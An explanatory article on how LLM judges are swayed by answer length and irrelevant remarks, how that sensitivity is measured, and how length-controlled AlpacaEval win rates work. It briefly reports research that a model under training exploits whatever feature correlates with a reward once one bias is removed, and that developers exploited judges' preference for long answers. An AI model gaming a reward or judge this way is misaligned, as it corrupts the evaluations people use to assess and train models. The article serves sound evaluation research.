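# Length and irrelevant-context sensitivity of LLM judges as capability grows

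## What does it mean for an LLM judge to be swayed by length or irrelevant text?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers usually come from another language model. The practice spread in 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive, and much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer that a program could check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper also found that some judges picked the longer of two answers even when the additional text was worthless.

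Many of these judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which the judge sees one question and two answers and picks one, or calls a tie. A short prompt for the job might read:

> Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer better serves the person who asked? Ignore the order and length of the answers. Give your reasons in a sentence or two, then write A, B or "tie".

Zheng and colleagues used a fuller default prompt. It includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", but it also lists depth and level of detail among the things to weigh. Deeper and more detailed answers are nearly always longer, so a judge has to distinguish useful detail from padding to follow both instructions.

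Leaderboards now convert LLM judges' verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from their wins and losses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which one of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash) judges each pair of submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings of this kind agree strongly with rankings by accuracy when questions have a correct answer, but open-ended questions don't allow that check.

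Judges also produce preference data, the pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" answers from which a model learns what to imitate. For the open model Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models and the top-rated answer became the chosen one, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). A model trained on such data can pick up the judge's preferences. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, this training moved Tulu's picks about 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's, although the data hardly mention brands.

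Finally, a judge can supply the reward while another model trains. A reward model is trained to give answers numerical scores for this purpose. The older kind outputs only a number. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) both describe adding a length penalty after outputs grew during training, though in Nemotron 3 Nano most of the growth was in reasoning that the judge never saw.

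### A longer answer, a padded answer and a stray remark

Suppose someone asks: "At what temperature does water boil, and does altitude matter?" Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Short | Water boils at 100 °C. |
| Complete | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Altitude matters: the boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres you climb. |
| Padded | The complete answer, and then: "To put it another way, at sea level the boiling point of water is 100 °C, and higher up it is lower, by roughly a degree per 300 metres." |
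| Short, with a remark | The short answer, with the note "Submitted on a Tuesday" beside it. |

A judge is right to prefer the complete answer to the short one because it addresses both halves of the question, not because it is longer. A judge that always chose on this basis would pick longer answers very often without being at fault.

Padding is text that makes an answer longer without adding useful content. A judge comparing a padded answer with a complete one should choose the complete one or call a tie. If it chooses the padded one, it shows length bias (also called verbosity bias), a preference for longer answers that their quality does not justify. A judge can also have the opposite bias and mark a good answer down for being long.

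The note about Tuesday tests for distraction, a change of verdict caused by content irrelevant to the question and to the quality of the answers. The judge compares the short answer with the complete one twice, once without the note and once with it, and the verdict should be the same both times.

Experimenters use remarks that are more likely to sway a judge than a mention of the weekday. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim that 90% of people believe the second answer is better, and a line of hesitation between the answers ("wait, let me think about it") that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The majority claim is a slightly awkward example of irrelevant text, since a real majority would be some evidence of quality.

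A judge may prefer longer answers because they are better, and in ordinary data this is so common that it hides the cases where length itself sways the judge. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs generated at several levels of quality, and in its human comparisons the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time. Always picking the longer output would have been far more accurate than the human raters, who picked the better one 66.9% of the time. So the fact that a judge often picks the longer answer doesn't show that length swayed it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more sensible target for reward models, which is that length may correlate with reward in general but should make no difference once correctness is held fixed.

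*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the cases experimentally. It split the quality that a judge perceives into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. An answer repeated three times, which tripled its length without adding information, lost to the original more often than it won.

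### Error and bias

A judge can also go wrong in a way that has nothing to do with length or stray remarks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a response which states that the square root of 36 is 7, because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers this to the correct answer has failed at arithmetic. They call this a judgment error and keep it apart from judgment bias. In slightly shortened notation, they write the verdict as

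$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

where $Q$ is how well each answer does the task, $Z$ stands for features of the answers that are irrelevant to the task, such as wordiness or tone, and $C$ is the context around the answers. An ideal judge would compute $f(Q)$ alone. Judgment error means that the judge misreads $Q$. Judgment bias means that $Q$ stays fixed, $Z$ or $C$ changes, and the verdict moves with it in a systematic way. Padding is a change in $Z$, and the note about Tuesday is a change in $C$. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses much the same idea for judges of computer code, with robustness as the absence of any such movement.

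$Q$ and $Z$ are hard to separate in practice. Zheng and colleagues took an answer that listed two processes in the central dogma of molecular biology and added rephrased copies of both items to the list. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and preferred the original, while GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version and called it more comprehensive. GPT-3.5's choice could be bias, but it could equally be an error, since the model seems to have mistaken the repeats for new content. Padding also makes an answer a little worse to read, so it changes $Q$ slightly. Zhou and colleagues also count a preference for specific details as a bias, though many readers want such details. The test designer therefore has to decide which features belong to $Q$ and which to $Z$.

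Greater capability should obviously reduce judgment error. A model that knows more arithmetic, law or chemistry will catch more mistakes, provided that it uses what it knows. (In the 2023 tests GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including ones it could solve when asked separately. With its own independent solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20.)

For bias the case is weaker, and a toy calculation shows why. Let $\ell$ be the difference in length between two answers and $q$ the difference in quality. Suppose longer answers are better on average, so that $q = \beta\ell + u$, where $u$ is the part of quality that length does not predict, with variance $\tau^2$. The judge gets a noisy reading of quality, $\hat q$, with error variance $\sigma^2$. If $u$ and the error are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of quality is

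$$w\,\hat q + (1-w)\,\beta\ell, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A judge that reads poorly has a large $\sigma^2$ and a small $w$, so it benefits from relying on length. As its reading improves, $w$ approaches 1 and the weight on length disappears. But suppose the people who labelled the training data also liked length for its own sake and gave it a bonus of $\gamma\ell$. A judge that learns to predict their labels will put a weight of $(1-w)\beta + \gamma$ on length. Better reading removes the first term but leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, and a stronger learner may even learn $\gamma$ more accurately.

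No real judge is this simple, but it matters a lot whether a judge favors longer answers because it can't evaluate them well or because it learned in training to prefer length.

### Where the preference may come from

LLM judges may prefer longer answers because human raters do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that people tended to favour the longer conversation in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them in those cases, and it often chose the longer conversation even when people had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned this preference from similar data, though they leave the cause open. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similar pattern in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, whose scores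 correlated strongly with length across 4,000 outputs.

People may favour length because they want thorough answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) raises this possibility as an objection to its own project, and questions whether the right correlation between length and preference is zero. People may also associate length with quality without noticing, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) supposes. In the toy calculation, thoroughness belongs to $\beta$ and the unnoticed association to $\gamma$.

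Human preferences cannot fully explain why LLM judges favour longer answers. In the preference dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, in which researchers and four LLM judges evaluated the same pairs. After controlling for citations and unique content, additional length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes (the estimate was slightly negative), but Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly favoured the longer answer. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, showed almost no preference. The controls are crude and may have missed some merits of the longer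 answers, but the researchers read the same answers, so at least some judges favour length more than these experts do.

Preference data can teach a judge to favor longer answers even if people have no preference for length, as long as the better answers in the data also tend to be longer. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), many of the chosen texts come from large commercial models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, and the rejected texts are more often short. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that half of OLMo 3's preference pairs simply match a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model with a rejected response from a much smaller one. If the bigger model also tends to write more, a judge trained on these pairs can get many of them right by picking the longer answer.

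### What "more capable" means, and what a falling score could mean

Researchers who ask whether better judges are less biased use "better" in at least three senses. The first is having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The fairest way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models within a family, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes small members of the Qwen3 family among its judges. The second is being released later. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares its 2024 judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five 2026 judges. The third is writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, rather than the sentence or two of explanation that an ordinary judging prompt requests. The cleanest test of this runs the same model with reasoning on and off.

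In practice, model size, training data and reasoning change together. A judge from 2026 may be larger than its predecessor, have different training data and reason by default, so if its bias score is lower, we can't tell which change caused the drop.

A lower score also doesn't show what kind of improvement took place. The judge may have become better at assessing quality, so that length itself no longer affects its verdicts. Or it may have learned to spot repetition while still rewarding features that tend to come with longer answers, such as more claims, detail or formatting. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take the second possibility seriously in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They study rewards in training and argue that when developers remove one bias from a reward, the model being trained can start to exploit another feature that correlates with it.

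A test with rephrased sentences adds only length, so it cannot separate the two readings. For example, Hu and colleagues' GPT-4 judge marked down the triple-pasted answer. But when they had GPT-4 answer the same instructions under a prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic, the judge preferred those answers to GPT-4's ordinary ones 70% of the time. Those answers may really have been better, but we can't tell from the win rate alone.

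A sharper test would add material that is new and true but doesn't help answer the question. For example, the complete answer about boiling water could also state that water freezes at 0 °C and that Anders Celsius proposed his scale in 1742. A robust judge should give no credit for either fact, while a judge that now rewards detail instead of length will prefer the answer that includes them.

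## How is the sensitivity measured?

The simplest method takes verdicts on ordinary answers and checks whether they go with length. For each pair, let $d$ be the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. The correlation between $d$ and the verdict is

$$r = \frac{\bar d_A - \bar d_B}{s_d}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ are the average values of $d$ when the judge picks A and when it picks B, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$, and $p$ is the share of verdicts for A. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs and $r$ was about 0.25, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

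Neither figure measures bias, because a longer summary may cover more of the article. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality for its human raters by generating new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones. But writing to a word count can change more than the length, so the new versions did not separate the two.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a test made up of questions about code, had people and LLM judges score the same answers. It correlated answer length with the judges' score minus the human score, which gave $r = 0.179$, or about 3% of the variance. Subtracting the human score removes the effect of any merit that people and judges credit equally, but also of any preference for length that they share.

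### Agreement when people prefer the shorter answer

Saito and colleagues proposed one of the first measures of length bias in 2023. They had GPT-4 compare answers that a single small model had written to three creative prompts, and when the gap in length was large, it almost always chose the longer one. Since those answers could have been better, they turned to pairs that people had already judged. Writing $h$ for the human choice and $j$ for the judge's, their measure is

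$$V = P(j \neq h \mid h \text{ is the shorter}) - P(j \neq h \mid h \text{ is the longer}).$$

If a judge disagrees with people on 40% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 10% of the others, $V$ is 0.30. A negative value means the judge favors shorter answers. Saito and colleagues call this accuracy parity, since $V$ is zero when the judge is equally accurate in both groups. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) still uses essentially the same formula.

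A judge with no length bias can still have a high $V$. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, people pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the judge picks it 90% of the time, regardless of length. When people pick the shorter answer, they are wrong half the time, because the longer one is better in so many pairs. The judge therefore agrees with them on 50% of these pairs, but on 85% of the pairs where they picked the longer answer. This gives a $V$ of 0.35, which is higher than GPT-4's.

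Those numbers are extreme. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people are right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 0.12. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 could still come from errors in the human labels. Such errors are a less plausible explanation for the gap between the two models, because they raise an accurate judge's score more than an inaccurate one's, and GPT-3.5 is presumably less accurate.

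The measure also does not account for how much longer the longer answer is. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length, since quite different curves can give the same $V$.

### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a preference for the longer one can't be a response to quality. The usual measure is a signed preference,

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{long}} - n_{\text{short}}}{n},$$

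where $n_{\text{long}}$ and $n_{\text{short}}$ count the verdicts for the longer and the shorter answer, and $n$ includes ties. It runs from −1 to 1.

Some studies measure length sensitivity on pairs of answers that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) used spoken answers whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens (words or pieces of words), and every judge it tested preferred the longer one. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where people called a tie and the judge did not. Because this figure excludes the judge's own ties, a judge that called a tie on nine pairs in ten could score high on it and still have only a small bias overall.

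A human tie is also only a rough guide to equal quality, since a rater may miss a real difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead built 50 pairs, each containing a response and a longer version that added elaboration but no new facts. Its Claude judge scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter version. The shorter version won only six more verdicts than the longer one, which could be chance.

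A judge that flipped a coin would score about zero on these pairs and look unbiased. To catch this, *Judging the Judges* added 25 pairs, each matching a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A good judge should pick the longer answer, and Claude did so 96% of the time.

### Adding a cue and watching the verdict

The other main approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether it does. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this in a benchmark called CALM. They start with a question and two answers, one of which is treated as better. A language model then rewrites one answer, or a fixed template adds a sentence to the prompt, and the judge compares the answers again.

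For the padding test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each of 500 maths and science questions. Both were meant to be correct and about equally long, but one was clear and the other muddled. GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the muddled one with sentences that were "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". One lengthened answer, reprinted in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ends "the pen's a dollar, dude, just one single dollar bill". For the distraction test, CALM leaves both answers unchanged and adds a note after them, such as one saying that Assistant A loves pasta.

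Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the better one in 80. An experimenter then pads the worse answer in every pair and asks the judge again. Twelve right verdicts become wrong, and five wrong ones become right.

| | Right after padding | Wrong after padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

Let $y_i$ be the verdict on pair $i$ before the change, $\hat y_i$ the verdict after it, and $t_i$ the right verdict. CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same:

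$$RR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i] = \frac{68+15}{100} = 0.83.$$

Zhou and colleagues use the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally right verdicts that become wrong:

$$BSR = \frac{\#\{y_i = t_i,\ \hat y_i \neq t_i\}}{\#\{y_i = t_i\}} = \frac{12}{80} = 15\%.$$

If 17% of a judge's verdicts change and its accuracy falls from 80% to 73%, the same experiment can be reported as 17% (all verdicts that changed), 15% (initially correct verdicts that became wrong) or 7 points (the loss of accuracy). A reader who compares one study's robustness rate with another's loss of accuracy will therefore see a difference between judges that may not exist.

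### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Some of those 17 changes may have nothing to do with padding. LLM judges often give a different verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again, partly because most of them choose their words with some randomness. Ye and colleagues measured this with a consistency rate, $CR$, the share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repetition. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* subtracts one rate from the other to get the excess change:

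$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR.$$

If repetition alone changes 6 of the 100 verdicts, $CR$ is 0.94 and $E$ is 0.94 − 0.83 = 0.11. This means padding changes 11 more verdicts per 100 than repetition alone does.

The subtraction can change how two judges compare. In CALM's distraction test, GPT-4o had a robustness rate of 0.790 and GPT-4-Turbo had 0.729, so GPT-4o looks less distractible. But GPT-4o was also more consistent on repeated prompts, at 0.925 compared with 0.856. Subtracting each judge's robustness rate from its consistency rate gives an excess of about 0.13 for both.

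The excess slightly understates the effect of a cue. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the cue would change by itself, $r$ the share that chance would change, and $s$ the share that both would change. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice ends up where it started. The observed changes are therefore

$$1 - RR = q + r - 2s,$$

and since $1 - CR = r$, the excess is $E = q - 2s$, which can't be larger than $q$ (if chance acts as often on the changed prompts as on the repeats). If the cue and chance act independently, then $s = qr$ and $q = E/(1-2r)$. In the example this is 0.11/0.88, or 12.5 verdicts in 100 instead of 11. The correction is small here, though it grows as a judge becomes less consistent.

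Sampling error is a bigger problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a bias only when the whole 95% interval for $E$ lies above 0.05. With 100 pairs, the interval around 0.11 would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.20, so the example judge would not meet that criterion. CALM's tests mostly use 439 or 500 items, which makes the interval much narrower.

### What a count of changed verdicts leaves out

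Zhou and colleagues criticize the robustness rate and the excess for ignoring which verdicts were right. A judge that always picks answer A gets a perfect robustness rate and an excess of zero. The two measures also don't show the direction of a change. Counting how often the judge picks an answer before and after it is padded does show this. In the example, the count rises from 20 to 27 verdicts, so the judge rewards padding on balance.

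Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were originally right, to separate bias from plain error. But the score then leaves out the five verdicts that padding turned from wrong to right. Across all 12 kinds of bias they tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's right verdicts turned wrong and 291 wrong ones turned right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points even though its bias sensitivity rate was 10.2%.

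They do report both counts, and use McNemar's test to check whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. For the worked example the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|12-5|-1)^2}{12+5} \approx 2.1,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.15. A split of 12 to 5 is weak evidence that padding made this judge less accurate.

The bias sensitivity rate also includes chance changes. If the six changes on repetition split evenly between the two directions, three of the 80 right verdicts would turn wrong without any padding, giving a rate of almost 4%. The rate is also calculated on different pairs for different judges. A stronger judge gets more of the hard pairs right, and these are often close calls that a small bias can reverse. This could make a stronger judge look more biased than it would on a shared set of pairs.

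All three measures can miss a bias that has already decided the verdict. If a judge always chooses the longer answer, and the worse answer in a pair is longer from the start, the judge is wrong both before and after the padding. The robustness rate counts this as a stable verdict, the excess shows no change, and the bias sensitivity rate leaves the pair out. CALM reduces the problem by requesting answers of equal length.

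Easy pairs can also hide sensitivity, because when one answer is far better, a cue may influence the judge without changing the verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* shows this in models that return a probability with each verdict. In most of its tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts these models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those they gave with more than 90%.

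CALM's padding test uses pairs so easy that GPT-4o picked the better answer 99% of the time before any padding. The distraction test uses pairs from preference data, where the answers are closer in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why bias was more pronounced there. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, a higher robustness rate for padding than for distraction doesn't show that padding biases the judge less.

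Checking the rewritten answers can also make a test easier. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs again after rewriting, and dropped those where it no longer agreed with the original human preference. This left 291 of the 500 pairs for length. The filter removes pairs in which the rewrite spoiled the better answer, but it also removes any pairs on which length misled Gemini, and those may be the most likely to mislead other judges.

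### Padding the better answer as well as the worse one

CALM pads only the worse answer. This catches a judge that rewards padding, because it becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer. A judge that punishes padding becomes more likely to choose the right one.

A second hypothetical judge is also right on 80 of 100 pairs, but it penalizes padding. When the worse answer is padded, none of its right verdicts change and 10 of its wrong ones become right, so its bias sensitivity rate is 0% and its accuracy rises to 90%. If padding the better answer instead turns 16 right verdicts wrong, the bias sensitivity rate is 20% and accuracy drops to 64%. A study that padded only the worse answers would report a bias sensitivity rate of 0% for a judge that marks good answers down for being wordy.

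With real judges, the excess depends on which answer is padded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* pads each answer in turn. For its five judges from 2026, the excess was 0 to 3 verdicts per 100 when the worse answer was padded and 10 to 19 when the better one was.

Some of the verdicts that change when the better answer in a CALM pair is padded may be fair rather than biased. Both answers are correct and the better one is mainly clearer, so padding removes part of its advantage. A cleaner test would use pairs in which the worse answer contains a factual mistake, because harmless repetition in the better answer should never make a judge prefer the mistaken one.

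### Should the baseline be zero or human?

Zero is the ideal score on most of these measures. Saito and colleagues argued instead that a judge replacing human raters only needs to reach the same verdicts as people, whether or not the longer answers are better. This makes sense if the aim is to get cheaper human labels, but if the aim is to find the better answer, a judge that copies people's tendency to favor longer answers is still biased.

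*PRIMEAPE* reports length preference relative to people, with scores ranging from +11.3 for GPT-4o-mini to −2.0 for Phi-4-mini, a small model. A low score may not show a lack of length bias, because people in such data usually prefer longer answers and a judge that chose at random would score below them. When *PRIMEAPE* excluded three judges whose verdicts had low validity, the average rose from +4.7 to +6.5.

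In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people and three LLM judges listened to pairs of spoken answers and chose the better one. The measure of length sensitivity is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.

| Judge | Chose the longer answer | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 points |
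| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue length more than people do, but they base this on only one judge, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which scored 17.3 points against 12.9 for people. The 95% interval for people runs from about 7 to 19 points, which includes the figures for both Qwen-Omni-Turbo and GPT-4o Realtime. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length much less than people did.

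The measure doesn't control for quality either, so it can't show how much of the people's or the LLM judges' preference for longer answers was bias. Because the study paired models with similar ratings as it went along, the two groups may have judged different pairs. The results suggest two of the LLM judges favored longer spoken answers about as much as people do.

Experiments with added cues usually have no human baseline. Ye and colleagues designed CALM to work without human raters, partly to keep out their subjectivity. But when a rewrite changes the verdict of nearly every judge, as some of the emotional rewrites did in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, either the judges share a bias or the rewrite made the answer worse. People would have to judge the same pairs to determine which.

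## How do length-controlled win rates work, and what do they leave in?

A length-controlled win rate tries to remove the effect of answer length from a leaderboard's scores, using verdicts the judge has already given. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A model answers each instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that this answer is better than one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's raw win rate.

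AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. That became a problem once developers competed for places on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues showed that adding one line to a model's prompt could easily change its raw score. The verbose version was "Answer with as much detail as possible", and the concise version asked the model to be brief without leaving out necessary information.

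| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

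The baseline has a 50% win rate by definition under its standard prompt. Asking it for detail raised that by 14 points, and asking it to be concise lowered it by 27. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level under their standard prompts, but a request for detail put Claude almost 9 points ahead.

### The regression

The correction starts from a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms. With $\ell$ for the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's, and the notation slightly changed, the prediction for model $m$ against baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

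$$P = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh(\ell/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,g_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is the standard deviation of $\ell$. The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so that the step from 200 extra words to 400 counts for less than the step from none to 200. In the instruction term, $g_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which might be much better at coding than at other tasks, say.

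To fit the regression, Dubois and colleagues first estimate every $g_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those values fixed and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, using only that model's 805 results, so a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change any other model's score.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, compute the probability for each instruction, and average:

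$$\text{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,g_x\big).$$

For example, suppose a model has a model term of 0.2 and, for simplicity, no instruction term. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 0.5, the length term is $0.5 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.38$. The raw probability of a win is logistic(0.58), or 64%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%. The regression attributes the 9-point difference to length.

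The 55% is a prediction about comparisons that never took place. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how often judges reverse their verdicts, points out that length control leaves the actual verdicts unchanged. It can reorder a leaderboard, but it has no effect on how often a judge reverses itself on a given pair. A judge that preferred a padded answer still prefers it after the correction, so a developer who uses the individual verdicts, for example to pick training data, gets no benefit.

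The estimate of $\phi$ depends on how the length gap between a model's answers and the baseline's varies across instructions. If the model wins more often where its answers are relatively long, $\phi$ is positive. If its answers are always longer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant and can't be distinguished from the model term in the data. Because Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of $\phi$, most of any advantage from length should then go to the model term, and the corrected rate will keep it.

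The penalty is meant to stop a particular kind of cheating. A developer can keep in full only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The model then loses when its answers are short and wins when the lengths are about equal, so a regression without the penalty predicts a high win rate at equal length. When this was done to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. The penalty reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

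### What it improved in 2024

In the table above, the baseline model's score moved by 41 points between the concise and verbose prompts before the correction, and by 10 after it. Across models, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from about 25% to 10% of the average score. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out things the reader needed.

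Length control also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, gained 14 points and 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned on preference data, whose answers were more than twice as long, lost 5 points and 8 places. The largest falls were among open models trained on human or AI preferences. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if the models' developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

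They also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. With length control, the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it's suggestive but not conclusive. The 38 models also included many weak ones that are easy to tell apart. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used only 20 leading models from Arena in April 2024 and found a correlation of 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 0.93 for their own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto.

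Arena is a slightly odd standard for testing a length correction, because its voters also favour longer answers. Yet removing the whole length effect from GPT-4's verdicts brought the ranking closer to theirs. GPT-4's length bias may have been so much stronger than the voters' that removing all of it left a smaller mismatch than removing none. Or developers may have optimised for AlpacaEval, where longer answers raised scores more easily. Either way, the 0.98 correlation with Arena is evidence that the corrected ranking is more useful, but weaker evidence that the correction removed only bias.

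### When length carries content

The regression sees verdicts and lengths. It has no measure of quality, so it can't distinguish a judge that rewards padding from one that rewards the content of longer answers. Suppose a judge has no length bias at all and its log-odds of preferring an answer are $k$ times the difference in quality. With quality partly related to length, as in the earlier toy calculation where $q = \beta\ell + u$, those log-odds are

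$$kq = k\beta\,\ell + ku.$$

With a perfectly fair judge, a regression on length will still give a coefficient of about $k\beta$. Setting that coefficient to zero removes credit for the part of the model's quality that comes with length. In the boiling-water example, a model that always explains the effect of altitude would lose some credit for doing so, because its answers are longer than "Water boils at 100 °C".

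The same difficulty turns up with human judges. In *JudgmentBench*, people preferred the excellent output to a weaker one 70.3% of the time when the excellent one was longer. After the weaker outputs had been rewritten at greater length, the figure was 43.7%. If length adds $L$ points to whichever output is longer and real quality adds $Q$ points to the excellent one, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7,$$

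which gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. With length balanced, the excellent output would win 57% of the time, and about two thirds of its original advantage was due to length. But since the rewrites may have changed more than the length, some of $L$ could be quality.

Hu and colleagues designed their split between desirability and information mass for this problem. They estimate information mass with a conditional entropy, roughly a measure of how much content an answer carries given the question. In one experiment, they kept this entropy roughly constant and used prompts to change the character of GPT-4's answers. Biased, inconsistent, illogical and toxic answers all won far less than half the time against ordinary ones, as did answers that GPT-4 was told to fill with trivia and tangents. Relevant and logical answers won more than half the time. In the other experiment, which compared the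 concise, ordinary and detailed answers described earlier, the win rate rose with the entropy.

On this view, length itself has little effect on the judge. Longer answers do better because they usually carry more information, and setting the length term to zero removes the effect of that information too. The evidence for this is reasonable when GPT-4 is the judge, but desirability and information are harder to separate than the definitions imply. A prompt to "limit details to the most crucial points" can make an answer incomplete, which surely makes it less desirable as well as less informative. Entropy also doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted information, since answers full of tangents had about as much entropy as ordinary ones.

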